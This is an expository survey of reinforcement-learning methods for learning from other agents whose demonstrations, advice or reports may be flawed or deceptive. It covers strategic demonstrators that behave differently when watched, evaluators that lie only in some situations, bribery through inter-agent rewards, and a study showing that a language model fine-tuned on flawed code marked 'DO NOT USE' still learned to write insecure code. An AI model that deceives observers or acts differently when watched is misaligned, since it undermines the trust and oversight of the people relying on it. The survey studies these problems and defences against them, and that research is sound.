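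The random draw ignores the state, so the expert and the learner take over in the same range of situations and the comparison is fair. But $\lambda$ is therefore an average over all situations, so the tenth robot cannot have a large share in the aisles and none on the ramp. The learner has to learn where the expert goes wrong through its own policy.

### The frozen lake

Affinita and colleagues tested the method with an expert that never reached its goal. A small object had to cross a simulated frozen lake of 36 by 36 cells, a third of them holes, along a route of 123 cells with 25 turns. Falling into a hole ended the episode, and the only reward was +1 for reaching the goal. On 30 per cent of steps, the object slipped, which turned its acceleration by 90 degrees. The expert planned the shortest path and steered along it, but this path passed close to the holes, and the expert did not account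 for slipping when planning.

All the methods had 20 million steps of training, and the table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Use of the expert | Success |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 0% |
| Cloning, then PPO | The learner copies the expert before practising | 0% |
| Kickstarting | An extra loss pulls the learner towards the expert's actions | 4% |
| Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning | The expert begins each episode and the learner finishes it | 28% |
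| Learned share | The expert and the learner alternate in blocks | 98.5% |

The learner got the route from the expert and learned from its own reward where to depart from it. Plain PPO never reached the goal, so it never received a reward. The learner that started as a clone followed a route that ended in a hole. With alternating blocks, the expert could take the object a long way towards the goal, and the learner's blocks added variations, some of which must have succeeded. Reward then made those variations more likely. The penalty for using the expert probably did not remove the expert too early, because until some episodes succeed, block results hardly vary and $\sigma$ is close to zero.

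Kickstarting and Jump-Start also combined an expert with reward, so how a method combines them matters. However, Affinita and colleagues had to adapt Jump-Start because it was designed for a different kind of reinforcement learning. The test also used only one map, and the expert's fault was easy to correct, since its route was right except that it passed too close to the holes. An expert that headed for the wrong destination would probably have helped much less.

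The learner also had to fall into holes to find out where they were, so this kind of training belongs in a simulator. The method needs an expert that can choose actions in the learner's situation, so recordings of the tenth robot would not be enough.

The expert's share of control depended on its quality. In a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, an expert with an accurate model of the physics kept some control for 9.8 million steps. An expert that assumed a tenth of the true masses lost its share after 2.2 million steps, and the learner still finished ahead of plain PPO. Across 25 simulated control tasks, the method was the fastest to reach a good score in 16. It did less well on a grid with lava, where the expert scored only 0.15 out of 1. The learner scored 0.42 there, compared with 0.06 for plain PPO, 0.58 for cloning followed by PPO, and 0.64 for the best fixed schedule of expert control.

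### PsiPhi-learning: judging another's route by one's own preferences

Imitating the cleaning robot, even briefly, would train the learner to pursue the wrong goal. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, instead separate what an agent's behaviour leads to from how much the agent values it. Their method, pronounced "sci-fi", uses three quantities:

- **Features**, $\Phi(s,a)$, are numbers that describe what happens in one step, such as contact with oil. They are the same for every agent.
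- **Preferences**, $w$, are the weights an agent gives to the features. Its reward for a step is $\Phi(s,a)\cdot w$, the weighted sum.
- **Successor features**, $\Psi^k(s,a)$, are the discounted totals of each feature that follow if agent $k$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaves as usual.

The value of agent $k$'s behaviour to agent $k$ is $\Psi^k(s,a)\cdot w_k$. The method finds the behaviour's value to the learner by replacing $w_k$ with the learner's preferences.

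Suppose the learner has watched the cleaning robot take both routes. The robot gives oil a weight of +1 and the packing station a weight of 0, while the learner gives oil −5 and the packing station +10.

| Route | Total oil | Total visits to packing station | Value to cleaning robot | Value to learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 8 | 0.5 | 8 | −35 |
| Detour | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 3 |

The cleaning robot prefers the ramp, but the learner can use the same predictions to decide to take the detour. SCALE gives each peer a single correlation, so it could learn to distrust the cleaning robot in general. PsiPhi-learning can reject the robot's trips to the oil and still use the robot's route to a charger.

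The designer does not have to supply the features or the preferences. The method first adjusts $\Psi^k$ and $w_k$ until they predict each demonstrator's actions, assuming that

$$\pi^k(a \mid s) \propto e^{\Psi^k(s,a)\cdot w_k}.$$

It then works backwards from the long-run totals to the features of a single step:

$$\Phi(s,a) \approx \Psi^k(s,a) - \gamma\,\Psi^k(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. If the predicted oil total is 8 now and 6 at the next step, and $\gamma = 0.9$, this step's contact with oil is $8 - 5.4 = 2.6$. Filos and colleagues call this *inverse temporal-difference learning*.

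The learner also practises, and uses the rewards it receives to estimate its own preferences and improve the shared features. It calculates the value of each action under its own policy and under every demonstrator's, always using its own preferences, and takes the action with the highest value. To guard against overestimates, it keeps two estimates of the successor features and uses the more pessimistic one. If no demonstrator's behaviour looks useful, the learner relies on its own policy, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

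Filos and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learner can fall short of the best possible return. Leaving out estimation errors, the limit is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_k \lVert w_{\text{learner}} - w_k \rVert,$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the features. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\phi_{\max} = 1$, a difference of 0.1 from the nearest demonstrator's preferences allows a loss of up to 2. The guarantee is therefore most useful when at least one demonstrator wants nearly the same as the learner. It also assumes that each demonstrator acts optimally for its own aims.

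### What the experiments found

In a motorway simulator, Filos and colleagues varied how relevant the other cars' behaviour was to the learner. When the other drivers had the same aims as the learner, pure imitation learned fastest and PsiPhi-learning was competitive. When the other cars stood still, imitation did badly and PsiPhi-learning did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. When the drivers had different target speeds, lanes and following distances, PsiPhi-learning clearly did best. It also did best in a video game where one demonstrator collected everything, another avoided the fruit the learner wanted and a third moved at random. These comparisons used only three runs per method.

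An experiment in a grid with coloured coins gives the best evidence that the method can use examples of agents seeking something to help a learner avoid it. The demonstrators collected red or green coins. When the learner's new task penalised both colours, it initially scored −0.4, compared with −1.0 for an imitation method. The learner reached the best possible score after one episode, because it only had to re-estimate its preferences. The imitation method had caught up when the researchers tested it again after 100 episodes.

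The stationary cars in the motorway test were unhelpful rather than deceptive, although Filos and colleagues call the test "adversarial". The results show that PsiPhi-learning can cope with irrelevant demonstrators, but they don't show whether it can cope with a rival that wants the learner to crash.

The method requires a label showing which agent produced each recording, and it learns separate successor features for each agent. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (Zheng, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces InFOM, which doesn't need these labels. InFOM infers a hidden intention from each pair of consecutive steps in a mixed data set and learns to predict the states that follow under that intention. For a new task, it samples 16 predicted future states and averages the learner's reward in them. In the warehouse, it could learn from pooled logs that some trips down the ramp end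 at the oil and others at the packing station, even if the logs don't identify the robot that made each trip.

Across 40 simulated tasks, Zheng and colleagues report a median improvement of 1.8 times in returns over other methods that first train on unlabelled data, and success rates 36 per cent higher. Versions that ignored intentions did worse in the two tasks where the researchers compared them. But two consecutive steps may not reveal what an agent is trying to do. For example, robots heading to different places look alike in the aisle before the junction where their routes split.

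### When the learner has no reward signal

Without a reward, PsiPhi-learning can predict where each route leads but cannot determine whether the learner should go there. The shared-control method has nothing to compare, so its learner can only imitate. A hazard the learner has never encountered causes a similar problem, because the learner cannot give it a weight.

Rare rewards can also fade from a learner's reward model. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* gives the example of an agent that only cleans and so may stop seeing rewards for apples. Its remedy is to keep training the reward model on stored steps that had a non-zero reward, which preserves what the agent learned from past crashes.

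Rankings can sometimes replace rewards. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, replace the usual assumption of inverse reinforcement learning, that demonstrations are nearly optimal, with a ranking. Their method, T-REX, looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the total rewards it predicts for two runs, the probability that run $j$ ranks higher is

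$$\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}.$$

If two runs have reward totals of 1 and 2, the probability that the second is better is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities match the rankings, and the learner then practises with that reward. In simulated walking tasks and video games, the learner often scored more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

A technician could therefore rank the tenth robot's shifts from worst to best, even if none was good. But the technician would have to know the order, and in the walking tests the researchers took it from the true scores. A ranking can also come from watching a beginner improve, since later attempts are usually better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies the theory of a similar problem, in which an observer sees only the states and actions of an agent that is still learning and must predict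 its reward.

### When the inferred aims are wrong

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that demonstrations alone cannot identify an agent's aims, because many reward functions can produce the same optimal behaviour. Other agents make the problem harder. If a robot waits at the top of a ramp, its reward function may penalise using the ramp, or it may expect another robot to come up.

*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends inverse temporal-difference learning to this case by predicting the consequences of each agent's actions while averaging over what the other agents are likely to do. In games with continuous movement, the inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when two agents cooperated. In a game where one agent tried to keep another from its target, the correlation was 0.72 for the agent heading for the target and 0.34 for the agent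 trying to stop it. Hostile aims may therefore be especially hard to infer, though this result comes from only one game.

Zhang and colleagues also studied five pairs of mice that had to reach the same place together to earn a reward. The inferred rewards suggested that leaders cared mainly about location, while followers cared more about staying close to their partner. A learner would therefore misread a follower's path if it took the path as evidence of a good location. The researchers do not claim to have found the unique true rewards, and they warn that their estimates are unreliable for states that rarely or never appear in the data.

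A learner using PsiPhi-learning can misjudge another robot's aims and still avoid copying its mistakes. The method assumes that the tenth robot is nearly optimal for some task, so it may infer that the robot aims to hit the racking. It can still correctly predict that the robot's turn leads to the racking, and the learner would reject that turn because of its own preferences. The mistake matters more if a designer uses the inferred aims to decide which robots to trust or to predict what they will do in a new building.

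A missing feature is more dangerous. If none of the observed robots behaves differently on oil and the learner has never touched it, nothing in training encourages the learner to form a feature for oil. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general limitation that successor features work only for tasks whose rewards are weighted sums of the chosen features. InFOM avoids this restriction by predicting future states, but its learner still needs a reward that penalises oily states.

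### When the demonstrator is acting for an audience

Filos and colleagues assume that demonstrators pursue their own goals and are not trying to teach the learner, and they leave strategic behaviour to future work. Even an honest teacher breaks this assumption. If a technician repeatedly drives a robot to the edge of the loading dock and stops there to show where the danger is, the method may infer that the technician likes being at the edge.

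A rival can exploit the assumption deliberately. It may be able to hide its aims just by visiting the wrong charger whenever the learner is watching. Misleading the learner about how the world works is harder, since a robot that reaches the packing station has shown that a route exists. But the rival can still choose which trips the learner sees. If it takes the ramp in view of others only on dry days, the learner's prediction for an oily day will be wrong even though every trip it saw was real.

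Shared control offers some protection, because an expert whose blocks lower the learner's reward loses its share of control, and the final policy runs without the expert. Until then, the learner imitates the expert's actions whether or not they earn reward. An expert that delivers bins quickly but damages the floor would keep its influence if the reward counted only bins. Before sharing control with another firm's controller, a designer should add a penalty to the reward for each kind of damage that matters. For recordings, it would help to include trips the other robots made with no sign that they were being watched.

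## Working out which agents to trust, and where

A rival robot that has taken the ramp only on dry days has an excellent record until the first oily day. A learner watching such robots has to judge where each one is trustworthy, as well as how trustworthy it is overall. When there is only one demonstrator, a single audited failure could be enough to change the learner's response, but the learner needs a way to track each demonstrator's reliability when there are ten that improve, get worse or have different aims.

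### Peer learning

*Peer Learning* (Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023) trained groups of agents that all began as novices. Each agent practised in its own copy of the task. At every step it asked the others what they would do in its situation, then carried out one of their suggestions or its own choice.

Derstroff and colleagues treat the choice of adviser as a bandit problem, with each peer as an option of unknown value. The values change during training because peers improve at different speeds, so an agent has to go back now and then to advisers it had given up on. It follows peer $j$ with probability

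$$\frac{e^{v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{v_k/\tau}},$$

where $v_j$ is its trust in that peer and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls as training goes on. Suppose an agent's trust in four advisers is 1, 0, 0 and −1. At $\tau = 1$ it follows the first 53 per cent of the time and the last 7 per cent. At $\tau = 0.2$ it follows the first 99 per cent of the time and the last practically never.

The agent can calculate trust in three ways:

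- **Critic.** The agent uses its own estimate of the suggested action's value, whoever made the suggestion.
- **Trust values.** The agent keeps a running score for each peer, based on the reward that followed its advice and the estimated value of the state it led to.
- **Agent values.** The group pools these scores into a shared leaderboard.

With the critic, an agent can accept a peer's advice in the aisles and reject it at the ramp. But a novice's own estimates are poor, so it may reject an expert's advice. The running scores build up evidence about each adviser, but each adviser gets only one score for all situations. In a refined version, the agent subtracts the value of what it would have done on its own, so a peer gets no credit for advice that added nothing.

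To test the method against sabotage, the researchers used a grid where agents earned a reward only on reaching a goal at the edge. One peer always suggested moving away from the goal. Good and bad advice both earned no immediate reward, so agents could detect the bad advice only by estimating its later effects. The group still learned faster than a lone agent. In another group, two learners had a fixed expert and a fixed novice as peers. They learned to avoid the novice, and they stopped relying on the expert once another agent outperformed it.

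Trust made much less difference when no peer was malicious. Across four simulated movement tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, lone agents averaged 59.7, agents that picked among other agents' suggestions at random averaged 65.0, and agents using all three kinds of trust averaged 67.1. Most of the gain therefore came from having other agents' suggestions to try. In the larger of two grid tasks, random picking had a higher average than using trust, 69 compared with 58.

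An agent with low trust in a peer ignores that peer's advice but never does the opposite. The method also needs peers that answer questions, which a rival firm's robot is unlikely to do.

### The free-energy social bandit

The learner that Mirzaei and colleagues designed needs only to see which options other agents choose. It starts from its own experience, which it expresses as a *Thompson sampling* policy, $\pi_{TS}$. This gives each option a probability equal to the learner's current belief that the option is the best one. The learner also estimates each agent's policy, $\hat\pi_i$, from a moving average of that agent's choices. For each agent $i$ it then looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

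$$F_i(\pi) = c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{TS}) + H(\pi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_i).$$

The first term keeps the policy close to the learner's own experience, with $c$ setting how strongly. The entropy $H(\pi)$ favours decisive policies, and the last term keeps the policy close to what agent $i$ does. The quantity takes its name, free energy, from a similar trade-off in physics. The best policy multiplies the two sources of information together:

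$$\tilde\pi_i(a) \propto \pi_{TS}(a)\,\hat\pi_i(a)^{1/c}, \qquad F_i = -c \ln \sum_a \pi_{TS}(a)\,\hat\pi_i(a)^{1/c}.$$

The learner calculates $F_i$ for every agent, including itself, and follows the policy with the lowest value.

Suppose a robot is 60 per cent sure that the detour is better than the ramp, and $c = 0.5$, the value that worked best in the experiments.

| Agent | How often it takes the detour | Free energy |
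|---|---|---|
| A decisive robot that agrees | 90% | 0.36 |
| A decisive robot that disagrees | 10% | 0.55 |
| The learner itself | 60% | 0.64 |
| A robot that turns at random | 50% | 0.69 |

The learner follows the first robot. If that robot leaves, the learner follows the second one down the ramp, against its own judgement, because the measure gives decisive agents higher scores. It goes back to relying on itself once it is about 63 per cent sure of the detour. If the ramp is worse, the learner's own rewards will soon make it that sure, but by then it will have driven down the ramp at least once.

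Mirzaei and colleagues prove that the learner ends up choosing the best option regardless of the other agents around it, provided that $c$ is between 0 and 1 and the learner adds a small constant to every probability. Because of the constant, the learner never stops trying any option, so in the long run it learns all their values and its own policy settles on the best. From then on, only an agent that has settled on the same option can match the learner's own free energy. The guarantee does not cover safety, since it depends on the learner trying the hazardous options too.

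The tests used ten options that gave a reward between 5 and 90 per cent of the time. In one test, the learner watched one useful agent, two that chose at random and three "opponents" that always chose the worst option. It picked out the useful agent, and when that agent was an expert it never followed the other five. Two earlier methods, which assume that other agents tend to choose well, did badly with the same six agents. When the only other agent was random or an opponent, the learner did about as well as it would have done alone. It also switched from following one agent to following another when the first gradually declined from perfect to random and the second did the reverse.

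Caution has drawbacks. When the only other agent was an expert, one of the earlier methods learned faster than the researchers' method unless they retuned theirs. The learner also tends to follow an agent that always takes the second-best option until the learner has enough experience of its own to do better.

The method does not use the information in opponents' choices. When Mirzaei and colleagues repeated the tests with two options, an opponent always took the worse one, so the learner could have been right every time by doing the opposite, but it ignored the opponent. The researchers acknowledge that such agents may show which actions to avoid, and they leave this to future work, along with learning to avoid others' hazardous behaviour.

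### Sources that are honest until it matters

Both of these learners use their own rewards to check other agents. Some learners have no rewards of their own and rely entirely on *evaluators*, people or programs that score what the learner does. In the warehouse, ten monitoring programs might rate each of the new robot's trips. An evaluator reports on the learner's actions, whereas a demonstrator acts for itself, but in both cases the learner has to decide which agents to believe.

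Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, gave each evaluator a single trust score. Now and then the learner compares the evaluators' reports with a fixed check, such as a safety rule, and updates each score $w_m$ by

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m\, e^{-\eta\,|y_m - z|},$$

where $y_m$ is the evaluator's report, $z$ is the result of the check and $\eta$ sets the speed. It then averages the reports using the scores as weights.

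In one test, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal worth 20 points while avoiding lava, which would lose it 50. Eight in ten evaluators praised a worthless square marked "candy" and reported lava as a loss of only 1 point. With $\eta = 0.5$, a single check in the lava would divide a liar's weight by about 40 billion. Learners that used the mean or median of the reports headed for the candy, while the learner with checks recovered the safe route. But the check could expose the liars only if the agent stepped into the lava.

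The researchers also varied the share of biased evaluators in a bandit task. They tested Dawid–Skene, a standard method that estimates each evaluator's reliability from its agreement with the others. It worked well when 20 per cent of evaluators were biased but failed when most were, because evaluators who agreed with the biased majority were then rated as reliable. The learner with checks handled both levels.

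If each source has a single trust score, a source can earn trust on one subject and lie about another. For example, an evaluator that reports lava correctly and lies only about candy would pass every lava check. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that a source can keep its influence only if its average error is at most twice the noise in the checks, but an average can hide a rare and serious lie. An evaluator that is wrong by 50 points once in 100 reports, and otherwise exact, has an average error of 0.5 points.

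### Why reports alone cannot settle the truth

In a later paper, *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) consider evaluators whose honesty depends on the situation. They state a theorem that no learner can solve this problem from the evaluators' reports alone, however it combines them.

For example, suppose that on oily days ten sources report on two routes, left and right. Three report that left is safe, three report that right is safe, and four give reports unrelated to the truth. In one possible world, left is safe, the first trio is honest and the second always reports the opposite of the truth. In another, right is safe and the trios have swapped roles. The learner receives the same reports in both worlds, however long it waits.

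If the learner goes left with probability $q$ and a wrong choice loses $\Delta$ points, it loses $(1-q)\Delta$ per oily trip on average in the first world and $q\Delta$ in the second. The two figures add up to $\Delta$, so at least one of them is $\Delta/2$ or more. Over $T$ trips, of which a share $\mu$ falls on oily days, the regret in the worse world is therefore at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\,\mu\,T.$$

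It grows in proportion to $T$, so the learner never improves. A vote or a median doesn't help, because it gives the same result in both worlds.

Ghasemi and Crowley's printed proof does not establish this. It also compares two worlds, but it fixes the dishonest sources' reports in advance. Those reports happen to be true in one world, so all the sources agree, while in the other the honest minority disagrees with the rest. A learner could tell the worlds apart by checking whether the sources disagree. Swapping the two trios' roles removes this difference, and the theorem's main conclusion then holds, with a slightly stronger bound than they state.

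A learner can still work out the truth when most of its sources are dishonest, provided it knows enough about them. If it knew that exactly three of the ten sources were honest and the other seven always inverted the truth, it could do the opposite of what the majority reported. In the example, it can't tell whom to trust because either trio could be the honest one. To decide between them, it needs information from outside the reports, such as an audit or a good reason to suspect one trio's motives.

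One accurate audit on an oily day is enough to show which trio is honest. An audit on a dry day does not help if both trios tell the truth on dry days. When audits happen at random with probability $p$ per trip, the expected wait for a useful one is $1/(p\mu)$ trips. If the robot audits 5 per cent of its trips ($p = 0.05$) and 2 per cent of days are oily ($\mu = 0.02$), the expected wait is 1,000 trips. A designer who suspects that oil is the critical condition should audit on the first oily day rather than at random.

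### Rare audits, with trust learned by context

Ghasemi and Crowley's remedy, CESA-LinUCB, learns how each source's reliability depends on the situation. It describes the situation with a list of numbers, $x$, and repeats these steps:

1. For each source $m$, it predicts the probability that the source is reliable in this situation, $w_m = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_m \cdot x})$.
2. It chooses the action with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty.
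3. It receives a score for that action from every source.
4. With a small probability, it also gets an audit that shows whether the action was good. It compares each source's score with the audit and adjusts that source's $\theta_m$.
5. It updates its reward estimates, counting each source's score in proportion to $w_m$.

Suppose one source's exponent $\theta_m \cdot x$ is 2 on dry days and −2 on oily ones. Its scores then have a weight of 0.88 on dry days and 0.12 on oily days. Because the weights are never negative, the method can only reduce the influence of a source that always inverts the truth on oily days. Unlike SCALE, it does not learn to reverse that source's reports.

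Leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\,d_{VC}}{p}} + d\sqrt{T} + \epsilon\,T,$$

where $d$ is the length of the list $x$, $d_{VC}$ measures how complicated the boundary between honest and dishonest situations can be, and $\epsilon$ is the error that the learner tolerates in a trusted source. Making audits four times as frequent halves the first term. The last term grows in proportion to $T$, so small errors in trusted sources are never averaged away. The result assumes that the model can represent the boundary and that audits identify reliable sources more often than chance would.

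Ghasemi and Crowley tested the method with ten simulated evaluators and five possible actions. Two evaluators were honest. Three told the truth in half of all situations and inverted it in the other half. The other five were yes-men that gave every action a score of about 1, the maximum. The researchers describe the full set of ten as 80 per cent adversarial.

The averages show where the danger is. Suppose a good action is worth 0.9 and a bad one 0.1, and the three agents that lie only some of the time all lie in the same situations, reporting 1 minus the true value.

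| Situation | Average score, good action | Average score, bad action |
|---|---|---|
| The three tell the truth | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| The three lie | 0.71 | 0.79 |

A simple average ranks the actions correctly in half of the situations, despite the yes-men. In the other half, the three liars outvote the two honest evaluators. A learner that checks its results only in the first half would find nothing wrong.

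In the experiment, regret kept growing for learners that used the mean or the median, and the median did worse. With CESA-LinUCB, regret levelled off at around 100. The method learned to trust the honest evaluators most, and it gave evaluators that lied only some of the time a weight that changed with the situation. It failed to learn the boundary when less than about 1 per cent of rounds were audited. Performance improved steeply up to about 5 per cent and little after that. Over 5,000 rounds, those rates are 50 and 250 audits.

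For comparison, Ghasemi and Crowley list a learner that uses only the audits, but they discuss no result for it, so it is unclear how much the ten evaluators added. The evaluators were simulated and never changed their behaviour, and the method assumes that nobody can tamper with the audits.

Yes-men are also hard to detect because they approve every action, so only an audit of a bad action exposes them. As the learner improves, it takes fewer bad actions, and the yes-men begin to look more reliable. A designer could reserve a few audits for actions the learner has rejected, ideally tested in a simulator.

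### Wrong trust and wrong distrust

Ghasemi and Crowley prove that trusting a dishonest source does more lasting damage in this setting than distrusting an honest one. Suppose a trip's true value is 0.4, and half of the reports the learner trusts are too high by 0.3. The learner's estimate settles at 0.55, and more such reports only make it more confident in the wrong figure. If the learner instead ignores three-quarters of its honest reports, its estimate is still centred on 0.4. The margin of error doubles, but four times as many trips would restore it.

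Regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$ after false trust, but only to $\sqrt{T}$ after false distrust. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that a learner should be slow to trust. This is sound advice when reports are plentiful and some honest sources remain, but it can fail when the report is a warning. A robot that wrongly ignores the only source that knows about the oil may never get the extra trips it needs to correct its estimate.

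### When the learner's own rewards can serve as audits

Unlike the learner in the theorem, a robot that delivers bins usually sees its true rewards, so it can check its sources every time it acts. If it takes the left route on an oily day and arrives safely, it has checked all ten sources at once. This is how the free-energy learner could manage when five of its six companions were useless.

Such an audit is worth doing when the robot can recover from a mistake. With the earlier rewards of +1 for a delivery and −50 for a crash, a robot that knows only that one of two routes is safe has an expected reward of −24.5 on its first oily trip. After that it knows the safe route, and 25 more oily deliveries outweigh the expected loss, so a robot that could refuse oily trips should still take the first one if it expects at least that many more.

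The calculation changes if a crash destroys the robot, because half the time it will make no later deliveries in which to use what it learned about which sources were lying. A fleet might accept losing one robot to save nine others, if the others can see the outcome. Otherwise the audit has to be done another way, such as by having a technician inspect the ramp, running a simulation or sending a cheap test vehicle.

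The more carefully a robot avoids danger, the less it can learn from its own experience about which sources to trust in dangerous places. If a source is right on every dry day and wrong on every oily one, a robot that stays in on oily days will never see it make a mistake.

### Rewards that come from other agents

A learner's rewards also stop being a fair check if other agents can add to them. Chelărescu reviews systems in which agents reward one another directly, so that agent $j$ receives

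$$r_j = r_j^{\text{env}} + \sum_{i \neq j} g_{i \to j},$$

where the first term comes from the task and $g_{i \to j}$ is what agent $i$ pays it. Such payments can help selfish agents cooperate, but they also let an agent pay others to learn the wrong thing.

Chelărescu's example is Harvest, a game in which agents collect apples that grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. An agent with an unlimited supply of rewards could reward the others for exploring less and then keep most of the apples. Suppose a novice would find nothing on its first 20 trips and two apples on every trip after that. If a rival gives it half a point for each trip it skips, staying home looks better from the start, and the novice may never make the twenty-first trip. No agent has lied, and every reward the novice received was real. Chelărescu presents this as a risk and does not test it.

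One safeguard is to record payments separately from task rewards and use only the task rewards when judging other agents. Another is to take each payment out of the payer's own rewards. Chelărescu reports that this version worked best in an experiment on gifts between cooperating agents. Deducting payments would make bribery less rewarding but wouldn't rule it out, since an agent can still gain from a bribe that brings in enough apples. He suggests further research on letting agents refuse payments from those with bad reputations.

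Reputations can also mislead, because an agent may cooperate for a long time in order to cheat when more is at stake. Chelărescu discusses a proposal to test agents repeatedly with chances to cheat, which assumes that an agent caught once will always cheat. He considers this unethical because it creates temptations just to see who gives in. Another option is to punish agents that do suspiciously well, but the learner must first find out whether their success came from deception.

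### How well people learn whom to trust

People can learn to use even a lying source if the feedback is clear. Schulz and colleagues asked 123 people to judge which of two policies, blue or green, was better for an imaginary planet. On each trial they saw the endorsements of five experts from a news station, gave their own answer and then learned the truth. Each participant met four stations, with 28 learning trials for each:

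- a helpful one, whose experts were each right 75 per cent of the time
- a random one
- an opposite one, whose experts were each right 25 per cent of the time
- a biased one, whose experts endorsed blue 90 per cent of the time when blue was better and 50 per cent when green was better

Participants learned to invert the opposite station's endorsements, and by the end they were almost as accurate with it as with the helpful one. They came to rely less on the random station but never quite ignored it. They first assumed that a station was somewhat helpful, so they took longer to learn about the opposite one.

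The biased station was harder, and it is the closest of the four to a source that is honest only in some situations. When three of its five experts favoured blue, green was 81 per cent likely to be the better policy, because more of the experts would usually have favoured blue if it were better. Participants were close to undecided in this case.

In a second experiment, 111 people were never told the correct answers. After each answer, they saw the views of an independent panel whose five members were each right 75 per cent of the time. With this weaker feedback, the opposite station misled them into scoring below chance in the first half of the trials. During the remaining learning trials, they did little better than ignore it. On average, they did not notice the biased station's slant.

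Unreliable sources can also affect how people treat reliable ones. In Vidal-Perez and colleagues' slot-machine experiments, people learned more from a truthful agent's report when it followed one from an unreliable agent. Good news also had more influence relative to bad news when the agent was less credible. A yes-man would benefit from this because it reports only good news.

### Discounting advisers who stand to gain

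Motives give a learner something to go on before it has any feedback. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* models an adviser who weighs the listener's reward, $R_L$, against its own, $R_S$:

$$\lambda R_L + (1-\lambda) R_S,$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 for a purely selfish adviser to 1 for a purely benevolent one. Suppose a credit card would lose the listener 5 points and earn the adviser 10. A friend with $\lambda = 0.9$ values the recommendation at −3.5 and keeps quiet. A stranger with $\lambda = 0.3$ values it at +5.5 and recommends the card. If the bonus were 1,000 points, the friend would recommend it too.

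If an adviser would recommend the card whether or not it was good, the recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the listener should ignore it. Advice that goes against the adviser's interest deserves extra weight. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a Republican newspaper endorsing a Democrat.

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two experiments on whether people reason this way. In the first, 626 people read about advice on a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earned either no bonus or one of $10, $100 or $1,000. People believed the advice less as the bonus rose, but the drop was smaller for advisers they thought cared about them. The model's average predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.94 or above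 in all three stories. However, a much simpler rule, benevolence minus incentive, explained as much of the variation in individual answers.

The second experiment separated the two explanations by linking the adviser's reward to the listener's. In the credit card story, for example, adviser and listener split the bonus equally. The simple rule still predicts that a larger bonus will reduce trust, but the 555 participants trusted the advice more as the bonus grew, as the model predicts. People therefore consider whether they would gain too, rather than automatically distrusting advisers who stand to gain.

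The researchers explained to participants how the rewards were linked, corrected their wrong answers and excluded another 83 people who had not understood. Everyone also knew the size of each bonus, which real advisers often hide, and nobody lost anything by believing bad advice. The experiments show that people can use information about motives when they have it, but they don't show that people look for it.

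A designer could build the same kind of caution into a robot by setting its initial trust in a rival firm separately for each subject. The rival's reports of blocked aisles deserve some trust at first, because both firms need the aisles clear, but its reports that a shared charger is broken deserve much less. Audits could then correct the designer's guesses.

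## Language-model agents and the failures of others

Suppose the new robot's planner is a language model. Its training text can show it other agents' behaviour, and might include accident reports from other warehouses. Training on this text changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Its *context*, the text it reads before choosing its next step, can also show it other agents' behaviour, for example through a message from another robot. The context affects the current task but doesn't change the weights. The fleet may also keep records of earlier attempts, and a program may copy relevant ones into the context.

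A result for one of these may not hold for another. A model can act on "this route is unsafe" when it reads it in a message, but when the same sentence is in training text, the model is trained to reproduce the words.

### Warnings in training text

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested whether a warning stops a model from learning the behaviour the warning describes. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on clean code mixed with different kinds of extra material. The model then had to write programs in which a security flaw was a realistic risk.

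| Extra training material | Outputs with flawed code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning at all | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code marked "DO NOT USE" or similar | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% |

The difference between training on marked and unmarked code was not statistically significant. Enkhbayar does not state the number of outputs per condition, but all six rates are consistent with 30. If there were 30, then 23 outputs were flawed with warnings and 25 without, and the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points either way. The warnings could therefore have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not stop the model from learning the flawed code, since only 5 of 30 outputs were flawed before training.

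The loss used in imitation explains much of this. If $x$ is the request, $w$ the warning and $c$ the flawed code that follows it, the log-probability of the training text splits in two:

$$\ln \pi(w, c \mid x) = \ln \pi(w \mid x) + \ln \pi(c \mid x, w).$$

Training raises both terms, so the model learns to write a warning and then to write flawed code after it. Every output from the model trained on marked code contained the warning format. A human reader might heed the warning, but an agent that runs the code gets the flaw anyway, because comments don't affect how a program runs.

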